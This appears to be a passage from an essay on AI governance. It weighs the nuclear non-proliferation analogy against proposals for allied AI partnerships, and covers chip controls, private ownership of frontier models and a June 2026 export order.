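Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, and that its value rises by degrees, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. For both reasons, countries would give up more by accepting restraint, and restraint would be harder to define. West Germany could promise not to make nuclear weapons and still have a modern economy, but few governments would promise to stay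 out of AI. A promise to stay out of frontier AI would amount to agreeing to remain some distance behind the leader.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the practice. Hatz argues that a comparison can supply concepts or warn against a policy even where the two technologies differ, and that it is useful to discover that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This argument justifies studying the nuclear treaty but gives little reason to copy it. A defender of Belfield's plan could add that it restricts only the largest training runs, so allies could still use AI throughout their economies and build smaller models.

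Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Belfield answers that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chip controls might restrain America's allies more effectively than China, because a European government could hardly smuggle in three million chips for a public project and has no domestic industry that could soon replace them.

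Another difference is that the American government owned the warheads it shared, whereas private companies own the frontier models. In June 2026 the commerce secretary needed only a single letter to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. Promising to keep serving an ally would be harder, because the government would need the company's cooperation for years. Belfield would secure that cooperation by letting the companies profit from the partnership, since buying them out would cost trillions of dollars. But he notes that the Defense Production Act, the law Washington might rely on, puts government orders ahead of all others. In a shortage of computing power, that could mean allied customers are served last.

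Leicht sees an advantage in private ownership. A developer with expensive data centres in an allied country would lobby the American government to exempt that country from any restrictions, and so would Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. West Germany had no advocate in Washington with a similar financial stake. It is uncertain how much this lobbying would achieve. Anthropic had strong reasons to resist the June order, but it took more than two weeks to get the order lifted.

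No rival has agreed to any of these plans. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues believe the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Allies do not need China's consent to share AI, just as NATO did not need Soviet consent to set up the two-key arrangement. But Soviet agreement helped turn American preferences into rules for almost every country.

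The Soviet Union wanted those rules largely because it feared a West German bomb. China has less reason to make concessions in return for European restraint in AI, since the strongest models it faces are American. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the five phases of his proposed partnership. He suggests reassuring them with edited results of safety tests, which a joint project would have to produce for its own members. Those results might reassure a rival that feared a surprise, but they would not give China a reason to limit its own models or stop publishing their weights.

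Access can also end overnight, as it did in June. A week after the order, Leicht said the shutdown had not violated equal access, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. That was true only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A company able to check would have kept its American customers and dropped the rest, which is the outcome his contracts are supposed to prevent.

Leicht expects that the companies would win exemptions for allies in such a case. Yet in *The Moonshot*, written the same month, he says of the Trump administration that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds" it. The contracts he proposes would also cover only models on the open market. He thinks an ally seeking restricted models such as Mythos 5 would have to meet security standards that Washington would probably set, including limits on ties to China. A contract for equal commercial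 access would not have helped the foreign partners that were still waiting for Mythos 5 after Washington lifted the June order.
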